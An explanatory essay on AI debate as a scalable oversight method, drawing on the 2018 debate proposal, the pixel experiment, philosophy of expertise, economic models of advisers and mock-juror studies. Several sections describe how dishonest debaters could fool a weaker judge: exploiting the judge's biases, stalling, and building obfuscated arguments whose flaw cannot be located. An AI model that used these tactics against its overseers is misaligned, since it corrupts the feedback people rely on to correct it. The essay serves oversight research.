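# Can a less capable judge tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when AI systems debate?

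## What is the judge in an AI debate asked to do?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to AI systems that outperform whoever is giving it.

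*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate over a proof that runs to thousands of pages and covers mathematics the judge has never seen. One AI system, Alice, argues that the proof fails and places its first error on page 1729, at Lemma 23.8. A second system, Bob, replies that this lemma is a trivial consequence of Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of these words mean, so Alice and Bob narrow the dispute to one inference, for example one about free functors, a notion from category theory. Both agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows some basic mathematics but no category theory can see that the conclusion follows from what both sides accept, and rules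 for Bob. Alice cannot switch to another objection, because she committed at the start to where the first error was.

In this example, the judge checks only the form of a single step. The judge trusts everything else because the opponent stood to gain from objecting and didn't. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they themselves wondered whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the other debater misses.

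Computer programs raise the same difficulty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model write a solution to a competitive-programming problem and argue for it, while a second model read the solution and agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The second model could help the judge, for instance by naming an input on which the program fails. Judges need such help even more with longer tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

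### Terms

A principal is someone who relies on advisers when making a decision. A principal who rules on an exchange between advisers is the judge. A model can also be the judge, and in training it mostly would be, because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict the human's verdicts and letting those models judge most debates. The two AI systems that argue are the debaters. A debater assigned to assess or attack another model's answer, like the second model in the programming experiment, is a critic.

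Researchers compare debate with simpler arrangements. In consultancy, an AI system with no opponent argues for an answer the experimenters assigned it, right or wrong. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for. In direct answering, the judge answers without reading any AI argument.

The judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways. With an information gap, the debaters have evidence that the judge cannot see, such as a long text, and the judge needs them to quote the right passage. With a capability gap, everyone has the same material, but the debaters reason better or know more. For example, a judge who can read a whole program but cannot tell whether it works needs help with the reasoning, and may also need that reasoning explained in simpler terms. Capability gaps matter most for supervising very capable systems, but they are harder to set up in an experiment, and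 much of the evidence comes from information gaps instead.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The judge's instruction can be as simple as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own probability of winning. Neither is rewarded directly for being right. One model can learn both roles by playing against itself, as programs had already done to learn to play Go better than any human.

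"AI safety via debate" gives the everyday example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't think another statement would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

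The full case for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and one debate follows one branch of it. That branch is informative only because the debaters chose it. If Alice could have raised any objection to Bali, chose the passport and lost on it, her other objections were presumably no better. This inference fails with weak debaters, since the losing side may have overlooked its best point. The same paper includes a result from complexity theory that, given perfect play, a judge limited to quick, error-free checks could use debate to settle far harder questions than it could check alone.

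With real judges, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It is intuitively plausible, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent can point to, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

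But the opponent has to be able to find that place. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may lie in ways that he cannot refute, which is one reason to have the same model play both sides. The problem can remain even when the debaters are equally strong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even when both know it is there. A debater who finds the flaw must still get the judge to accept it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Since a debate follows a single branch, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters take for granted but the judge does not believe.

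Under the original rules, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. But experimenters often force one side to lie, as Irving and colleagues did in their own experiment. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should end up honest.

### The experiment with pixels

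Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (points in the pen stroke). Two debaters saw the complete image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge had four or six.

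In the main version, each debater declared its digit before the first move, and the judge compared only those two digits. The liar had some compensation for this, because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. In a second version, the liar declared nothing and won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit.

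| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar declares nothing | Debate, both declare a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column holds the figures that people usually cite. In the middle column, as in the baseline, the judge has to choose among all ten digits, and the gain is much smaller. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the games without a declaration. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can switch to whichever wrong one the pixels happen to favour. Early commitment, which kept Alice from changing her complaint about the proof, accounts for much of the benefit in this experiment.

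The test was also hard on honesty because the debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the liar could search directly for the judge's weak spots. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could show only nonzero pixels, which kept an honest debater from pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest debater therefore lost most often when the rules ruled out the evidence that would have settled the question.

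The experiment provides fairly little evidence about argument in language. The debaters had a better view of the image than the judge, but no better reasoning to offer. The authors describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", so the experiment tests an information gap. The debaters could also reveal only genuine pixels, whereas in language they could make false statements. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's short public account of the work, treats each pixel as a stand-in for a point in a discussion. It explains the result by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This explanation restates the central claim in a setting where it is easy to believe. An experiment on handwritten digits cannot show whether the considerations for and against a disputed proof favour the truth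 in the same way.

In some informal games, two human debaters saw a photograph, and a judge who could not see it had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could tell the judge anything, true or false, and each could reveal one genuine pixel. The honest player usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) warns that this may be because the liars were human. A judge could ask each side to spend fifteen seconds naming details of the picture, and a person making things up will struggle at that speed, but an AI system might not.

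The same article reports a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, which would have taken one sentence. This is one anecdote, and the organisers later changed the format to let a judge ask questions. Still, it shows that an honest expert who knows the answer can lose because the judge misunderstands the question, a kind of failure that the pixel game leaves out.

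### A verdict as a decision and as a reward

In the 2018 proposal, debates during training shape what the system learns to answer, and afterwards it answers questions directly, with no need for a debate. But a principal could also read a debate to make an immediate decision, such as whether to install a particular program. A wrong verdict causes different harm in each use.

The cause of a judge's mistakes matters much more in training than in a single decision. If a judge is right nine times in ten, a principal relying on it for one decision has a one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong, whatever the cause. In training, if the mistakes are random, a debater wins nine times in ten when it is right and once in ten when it is wrong, so training pushes towards being right. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. If all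 the mistakes instead came from one weakness, such as believing any argument that cites a theorem by number, a debater could use such citations to win from the wrong side every time. Training would make these arguments more common, and the judge's accuracy would fall below nine in ten.

Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge does more harm in training by endorsing a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, since endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This seems correct as long as the rejections are scattered, but a judge who always rejected a certain kind of correct answer would presumably teach the model to stop giving it.

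How much error a principal can live with depends on the stakes of each decision. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to retrain the system. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, he argues, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system should grow no faster than about $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as the system keeps learning. (He can prove such a bound only under assumptions that neural networks do not meet, and expects something similar to hold for them.)

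No judge supplies a perfect signal. If the trained system still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, and the bound becomes roughly $\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$. The new term allows a further loss of up to $\rho\varepsilon'$ per decision, however long the system runs. That is tolerable when $\rho$ is small, but not when a single error could be a disaster.

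Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, therefore covers a deliberately confined setting. A research agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a scientific paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The developers use debates to evaluate the agent's actions as it works, and they use the paper only if it passes every one of several further debates. Repeating the debates protects against chance errors, but much less against a flaw that fools the judge in the same way each time.

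### Three questions about the judge

The judge is asked to tell sound arguments from those that merely persuade. A debater trained to win has a reason to learn the difference only if the judge's verdicts reflect it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the danger that capable systems may learn to win by exploiting the judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. The judge must also have something to check. If two debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge never can, debating the result won't help the judge.

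Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can check the judge's verdicts on them. Experimenters have to use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and then hope that the result carries over. They also need debaters who are good at winning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asks whether the winning strategy is honest, and an experiment with unpractised debaters could find that honesty wins when a better liar might have beaten it.

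Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, assume that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between AI systems and their supervisors widens, so they plan to use AI systems in the oversight. Stronger debaters should be better at both exposing flaws and hiding them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but magnifies the biases of judges below it. The article offers this only as an intuition, and acknowledges that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

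## When can a layperson learn the truth from experts who disagree?

Philosophers were discussing judges who know less than both sides long before AI systems existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Jurors and patients face a version of this problem whenever two specialists contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who must choose between two people who both claim expertise. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts, and he won't become an expert in time to decide. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes have good reasons to believe one expert over the other, whereas the philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman looks for what those reasons could be.

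### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice could consider about two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can start with the experts' arguments, but much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. Statements he can assess are "exoteric". If he could assess all of an argument's premises, and how well they support the conclusion, he could believe the conclusion for the expert's own reasons. Goldman calls this direct justification and expects it to be hard to get, because the premises that matter are usually esoteric and the opposing expert will dispute how much they prove.

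The novice may still have indirect justification for believing one of the experts. Suppose one expert has a reply to everything her opponent says, and the opponent has no reply to her. The novice can't tell whether any of her replies are correct, but he can ask what best explains the pattern. One reasonable explanation is that she knows more, and from that he can infer that her conclusion is probably right.

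Inferring expertise from debating performance is fragile, and so is inferring truth from expertise. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The novice sees only that an expert replied, not whether the reply was any good, so someone with a ready but empty answer to every point looks the same to him as someone who has mastered the subject. The inference from expertise to truth works only if the experts differ in how much they know. When one AI model argues both sides, the two debaters know the same amount, so a better performance by one of them is evidence of truth only if the true side is easier to argue.

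Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe a hypothesis $H$. By Bayes' rule, learning both facts multiplies the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}.$$

Suppose each expert believes $H$ 70% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, and the novice starts at even odds. Learning that one expert believes $H$ should raise his confidence in it to 70%. If a second expert agrees and formed her view independently, his confidence should rise to about 84%. But if she believes whatever the first expert believes, she would agree whether or not $H$ is true, so he should stay at 70%. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who sometimes disagrees, provided she is just as likely to agree when the first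 expert is wrong as when he is right. *When experts disagree*, by Coady, accepts that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. The arithmetic is correct for an expert who always follows another, but a novice will seldom know that an expert does so.

Information about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. So a novice who knows only that a drug company paid for a study has some reason to discount it. Knowing experts' interests is less useful when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field has the same bias.

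He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can sometimes check a claim later even if only an expert could assess it when it was made. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a person who has no idea why an air conditioner failed can see that it runs again after a repair. If an expert keeps being right about such things, and there were too many possible answers for lucky guessing, a novice can conclude that she knows something he doesn't. But novices often can't get the record. A juror, for example, can't go out and investigate the witnesses.

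Goldman reaches a mixed verdict on whether a novice can tell which expert to believe. The task is harder for someone judging a debate between two copies of one AI model, because the copies have the same track record, the same credentials and the same amount to gain from winning. None of this evidence favours either side, so the judge has only the arguments to go on and has to check some part of them.

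### A judge who can check nothing

Suppose a judge is choosing between two answers, A and B, with one debater assigned to each. Before the debate, the judge gives A a probability of $p$. If the judge can't check anything, each debater can make the same statements whichever answer is true, and the judge's response depends only on those statements.

The debaters know the truth, but it makes no difference to their game. Their options, the judge's responses and the reward for winning are all the same whether A or B is true. Since one debater wins exactly when the other loses, the game is zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies (assuming a finite number of possible exchanges). By this theorem there is a number $v$ such that A's debater can secure at least a probability $v$ of winning, whatever the opponent does, and B's debater can hold A's to at most $v$. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When)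 Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use the same property of zero-sum games, that all optimal play has the same expected result. So when both debaters play optimally, A wins with probability $v$ if A is true, and also with probability $v$ if A is false. The judge's accuracy is

$$p v + (1-p)(1-v).$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is $0.7v + 0.3(1-v)$, or $0.3 + 0.4v$. The maximum is 0.7, at $v = 1$, where the judge always rules for A and could have skipped the debate. A judge who tries to be fair by giving both sides an even chance will be right only half the time, which is worse than ignoring the debaters and always choosing A. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, accuracy is one half for any $v$.

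A clever judge can demand consistency, detail and confident answers to hostile questions, but these don't help if a liar can supply them as easily as an honest debater. The judge needs a check whose result depends on which answer is true. Economists have a similar result for advisers. Vaccari (2021) notes in *Competition in Costly Talk* that when lying has no downside for the advisers and their interests conflict, the decision-maker can learn nothing from them.

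The argument assumes that debaters are equally good at arguing either side, so it doesn't cover liars who give themselves away, as people may have done in the games with photographs.

Now suppose the judge catches a false claim with probability $d$, never rejects a true one by mistake, and otherwise flips a coin. With even priors, accuracy is

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

A judge who catches a fifth of false claims is right 60% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the judge must catch four-fifths of them. The honest debater wins with probability $(1+d)/2$ and the dishonest one with probability $(1-d)/2$. In this example the difference, $d$, is also the truth advantage, which is how much more likely a debater is to win arguing the true side than an equally skilled one arguing the false side. The dishonest debater will look for the lie that is hardest to catch, so $d$ has to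 be the judge's success rate against that lie, not a typical one.

If the judge favours one answer before the debate, flipping a coin when it catches no falsehood ignores that preference. Suppose the judge's prior for A is 0.7, and it catches a debater's falsehood with probability $d$. A judge who rules for A unless it catches A's debater in a falsehood is right with probability $0.7 + 0.3d$. A judge who flips a coin when it catches neither debater needs a $d$ of 0.4 to do as well as always choosing A.

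Real judges also reject true claims. Suppose the judge rejects only the false claim with probability $d$, rejects only the true claim with probability $e$, and flips a coin in all other cases. With even priors, accuracy becomes $(1+d-e)/2$. A judge who grows more suspicious of both sides gains no accuracy if $d$ and $e$ rise by the same amount.

### Opposed interests and hard evidence

The answer changes when the two sides can present evidence they cannot fake. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information if the information they supply is verifiable. In models of this kind, a party can withhold a fact but cannot misreport it.

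Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between experts to learn the truth. Suppose a car dealer has the car's service record and can choose whether to show it. A shrewd buyer will assume that a dealer who withholds the record has something to hide, so a dealer with a decent record will want to show it. This works only if the buyer knows that the record exists, what it would cover and what the dealer wants. When the decision-maker is not so sophisticated and well informed, competition is not generally enough to make up for it. For example, a second salesman who also wants to sell the car will be no more willing to show a bad record.

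But suppose a rival dealer also has a copy of the record and wants the buyer to walk away. The first dealer will show the record if it is good, and the rival will show it if it is bad, so the buyer no longer needs to infer anything from a dealer's silence. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the general mechanism, in which the truth comes out if some adviser wants it known, whatever it is. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker can need less prior knowledge and strategic sophistication, or even none.

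This result is encouraging for AI debate, where the designers can make the debaters' interests as opposed as they like. Providing evidence the judge can verify is harder. A car buyer can read a service record, but a less capable judge may have a complete proof and still be unable to tell whether a given lemma follows. The proof is verifiable in principle, but not by this judge, who may learn no more from two debaters disputing the lemma than from two people making unsupported claims.

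Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied advisers whose statements nobody can verify. Two fully informed experts speak in turn before a decision-maker chooses an action, such as the size of a budget. Each expert wants a somewhat larger or smaller budget than is best for the decision-maker. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better than consulting one, and a further round of rebuttal may reveal the whole truth.

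This doesn't contradict the limit for a judge who can check nothing, because these experts are only partly opposed. An adviser who would like the budget to be 10% too high doesn't want it to be ten times too high, so both advisers have some interest in keeping the decision-maker roughly informed. Debaters have no such common interest for the judge to use when one must win and the other lose. Designers still have a reason to make debates zero-sum, because debaters may otherwise gain by colluding at the expense of accuracy, as Kovařík and Carey point out.

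Vaccari's own model falls between models where advisers can lie without consequence and models where they cannot lie at all. Two advisers know how good an option is. One wants the principal to accept it and the other wants it rejected, and each reports a number for its quality. An adviser loses nothing by reporting the true number, but loses more the further the report is from the truth. If winning is worth $u$ to an adviser and each unit of exaggeration loses them $k$, then no lie larger than $u/k$ is worth telling, so doubling $k$ halves the largest worthwhile lie.

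Vaccari finds that the principal still learns only part of the truth. In some equilibria the principal always chooses correctly, but these require it to assume, when a report is unexpected, that an adviser has deliberately harmed his own case. Under more sensible beliefs, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and otherwise exaggerates, and the principal sometimes chooses wrongly. When the two advisers are evenly matched, the principal's best policy is to side with whoever makes the more extreme report. This policy would be terrible if lying carried no penalty, but it works here because the penalty for an extreme report is small only when the report is close to the truth. For AI debate, this seems to mean that a penalty for lying helps even if it is too small to stop all lying, but that the penalty has to depend on what is true, which brings back the problem of how to check it.

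### When there isn't time for all the evidence

Even evidence that nobody can fake may not be enough for a judge to learn the truth if there is too much of it. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical framework for this and other problems of debate. As in the 2018 game, the debaters know the state of the world and a judge splits a fixed reward between them. They assess a set of rules by how far the winning answer can be from the truth when both debaters play optimally, and they call the debate truth-promoting if this error is always zero.

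Their main example, feature debate, generalizes the game with pixels. The world is a list of features, and each argument reveals one of them. The debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could test it. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal, but hears only $N$ arguments from each side. Each debater tries to give an answer that is closer than the opponent's to the judge's final estimate.

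If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the honest debater can reveal all of them and the opponent cannot prevent it, so the debate is truth-promoting. With $N+1$ features, this guarantee fails, and the error on a scale from 0 to 1 can reach 1 in the worst case. For some questions, it averages one half.

Debate can mislead a judge partly because some questions are easier to argue from one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all twenty of its bolts are sound, the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be faulty as sound, and each side has ten turns. All the bolts are in fact sound. The honest debater shows the judge ten of them, while the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. The judge now puts the chance that the other ten are all sound at 1 in 1,024 and decides that the bridge is unsafe, even though nobody has lied and the judge has reasoned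 perfectly. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.

On other questions, the judge's view can change with every argument. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, a judge who expects most of them to be off will be confident after every turn, but will change its mind each time it sees another switch that is on.

A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that would ruin the honest side's case. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. If one problem takes five facts to solve, the dishonest debater can use up five of its opponent's turns with one of its own.

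Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of the speakers to detect debates that have gone wrong. If speaking last makes a large difference to the rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test works well for the switches, but it would miss the problem with the bolts, because the honest debater can show ten bolts whether it speaks first or second, and it loses either way. The absence of a large order effect is therefore only weakly reassuring.

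The judge is more likely to reach the truth when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds on an answer), and each debater presents its strongest arguments. The judge's final error depends on what the two sides did not have time to say, and it can still be large. Suppose the case for A consists of three arguments worth 2 each, and the case for B consists of twenty arguments worth 0.5 each. Together they favour B by 10 to 6, which from even odds gives A a probability of about 2%. But after three turns each, the judge has heard 6 points for A and only 1.5 for B, and gives A a probability of about 99%. The judge leans towards B only after the thirteenth turn. Short debates therefore favour a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weak ones.

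Kovařík and Carey also consider questions on which some features matter much more than others. In their example, each feature matters half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals a single binary digit of one feature. After $N$ arguments from each side, the error is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}$, where $L$ measures how strongly the answer depends on the features overall. This bound is $L/8$ after nine arguments from each side and about a thousandth of $L$ after a hundred. A judge can therefore get close to the truth without hearing everything, if the remaining facts can't matter much.

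Kovařík and Carey think that making general claims and having to stand by them is critical to the success of real debates, but feature debate doesn't let debaters do this. In the bridge example, an honest debater could ask the opponent to name a faulty bolt. If the opponent named one, the judge would need to inspect only that bolt, which takes one check instead of twenty. Theories of recursive debate, in which debaters keep breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones, start from this idea.

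### Opposing experts before a jury

Kovařík and Carey's judge weighs every piece of evidence correctly, but courts rely on jurors, who may not notice that an expert's study was badly designed. Levett recounts in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that the US Supreme Court, in its 1993 *Daubert* ruling on scientific testimony, considered opposing experts an effective safeguard against junk science. Psychologists have tested this claim by giving mock jurors different versions of the same case.

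Without help, some jurors miss a basic flaw in an expert's study, such as the lack of a control group. McAuliff and Kovera (2008) had people reporting for jury duty read a case about a hostile work environment. The plaintiff's expert described her own study of how men react to sexualised television commercials. The study had a control group in some versions of the case but not in others. When it had one, only jurors who tend to enjoy effortful thinking rated the study more highly and were more likely to find for the plaintiff.

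The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* asks whether judicial instructions, cross-examination or opposing experts might make up for this. Levett and Kovera tested opposing experts with a written trial transcript in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*. They varied the quality of the defence expert's methods and whether the prosecution offered no expert, a standard opposing expert, or one who specifically addressed those methods. Opposing experts made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no more sensitive to the flaws. If the safeguard had worked, jurors' opinion of the flawed testimony would have fallen much more than their opinion of the sound testimony.

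Suppose, for example, that jurors rate both a sound study and a flawed one 7 out of 10 when there is no opposing expert. If an opposing expert made them more sensitive, the sound study might stay at 7 while the flawed one fell to 4. If the expert only made them more sceptical, both might fall to 5. The jurors would look more critical in either case, but in the second they would be no better at telling good science from bad, and $d$ and $e$ in the earlier formula would have risen together.

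This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that jurors only need to hear the other side, since even an expert who addressed the methods directly did not have the intended effect. It is weaker evidence about AI debate. A juror reaches a verdict on the whole case and doesn't have to say which expert is right, so the result doesn't measure how often jurors judge the experts correctly. Expert witnesses also mostly answer lawyers' questions, whereas the debaters in the 2018 proposal should argue with each other until their disagreement comes down to one step that a layperson could check. The jurors' weakness may not be permanent, either. Levett, who ran three further studies on why the safeguard fails, notes that people may be able to learn to make more sophisticated judgments about scientific quality. Such training could raise $d$ without raising $e$, which adding another expert did not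 do.

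## How little must the judge be able to check, in theory?

Mock jurors had to assess an expert's whole study, but the judge in a recursive debate may only have to check the one small claim left when the debaters finish splitting up their dispute. Researchers have used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to work out how small that final check can be and what the debaters must be able to do.

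### A disputed sum

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,200, but Alice says it is 51,201. The judge has the list but no time to add it up. Under the rules, Alice must also state the total of the first 512 numbers and the total of the last 512, and her two figures must add up to 51,201. The true totals of the halves add up to 51,200, so she has to be wrong about at least one half. If the halves really total 25,000 and 26,200, she might say 25,000 and 26,201. Bob has added up the list, so he knows to pick the second half.

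Alice now has to divide 26,201 between two groups of 256 numbers, and again at least one of her figures must be false. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number. If Alice says it is 48, for example, the judge looks at the list, sees 47 and rules for Bob. If Alice had stated the right total, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had no false one to pick.

The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would take only ten more halvings. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes in a huge range, where the judge finishes by testing whether one number is prime.

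This judge needs to be able to add and read a list, but Bob is the one who needs to know where the error is. The parts of the problem also have to combine in a simple way. Irving and colleagues say that narrowing a dispute works perfectly when considerations combine by an operation like addition, but that they don't know whether it gives the right outcome in general.

Now suppose the judge is careless, and at random accepts 1% of false steps and rejects 1% of true ones. A lying Alice has to get a false step past the judge and loses the debate if the judge rejects it, so she wins at most 1% of the time. An honest Alice has to get eleven true steps past the judge, so she loses about 10% of the time. The judge can reduce that to 1% by checking only the step that Bob objects to, and a lying Alice will still win at most 1% of the time. This doesn't help if the judge always makes the same mistake,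 because Alice could choose a false step that the judge will always accept.

### What perfect debaters could prove

The halving procedure is one case of the theorem in the 2018 proposal. A judge is polynomial-time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a question of length $n$ takes $n^2$ steps, doubling its length quadruples the work. If it takes $2^n$ steps, adding just one symbol doubles the work, so longer questions soon become infeasible to judge.

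PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can run for exponentially many steps in a small memory by reusing the same space. For example, it can go through $2^n$ numbers one at a time and keep only a running count. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

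The proof treats a debate as a logical formula. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure and $q$ the question. A judge working alone can settle only what $H(q)$ settles. If one AI system proposes a solution $x$ and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an $x$ that passes?", which is the class known as NP. If Bob may reply to $x$ with an objection $y$, Alice wins when she has a proposal that survives every objection:

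$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". By a standard result, formulas with polynomially many such alternations can express every problem in PSPACE. One example is whether the first player can win from a given position in a game of Go of limited length. To settle this, the debaters play the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

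Optimal play means that a debater always finds a winning statement if one exists, as a perfect Go player would always find a winning move. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, so they offer the theorem as an analogy. They also leave open whether debaters who play almost optimally would be almost honest.

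Under the theorem, a judge who could follow only a few statements at a time would be enough, although people working this way would probably make more mistakes. But $H$ has to be free of error, and the theorem shows only that each problem has some suitable judge, not that a particular person is suitable.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could win the dispute about the sum because he could tell which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that people arguing about physics problems often could not. Their judges were online workers who had answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly, so that they could reason but did not know the subject. Dishonest debaters tried various tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning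 of an ambiguous statement later on, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know what the debate has since turned to. (With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the early part played the copy.)

They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. Their example from formal logic shows how to make one. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement $F$. She picks a statement $G$ that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims that $G$ is true and that $G$ implies $F$. Together these claims prove $F$, so one of them must be false. It is the first if $G$ is false and the second if $G$ is true, so Bob cannot tell which, because he cannot settle $G$.

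Alice can defend each claim the same way, with a new unsettled statement each time. Every layer doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is still false. After ten layers she has 1,024 claims, as many as the numbers in the list, but Bob now has to guess at every split. Although he is certain that $F$ is false, he finds the flaw with probability 1/1,024. In general, a random challenge to an argument with $N$ steps and one flaw succeeds with probability $1/N$. Training would reward Alice's lie about 1,023 times for each time the judge caught it.

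The judge could try ruling for Bob whenever Bob says he is sure the argument has a flaw, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other confidently says is wrong somewhere. Whichever step the judge checks will almost always be correct.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Alice can claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say where her argument fails. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool anyone for long, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder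 than testing for primality, so his failure to find a factor means little.

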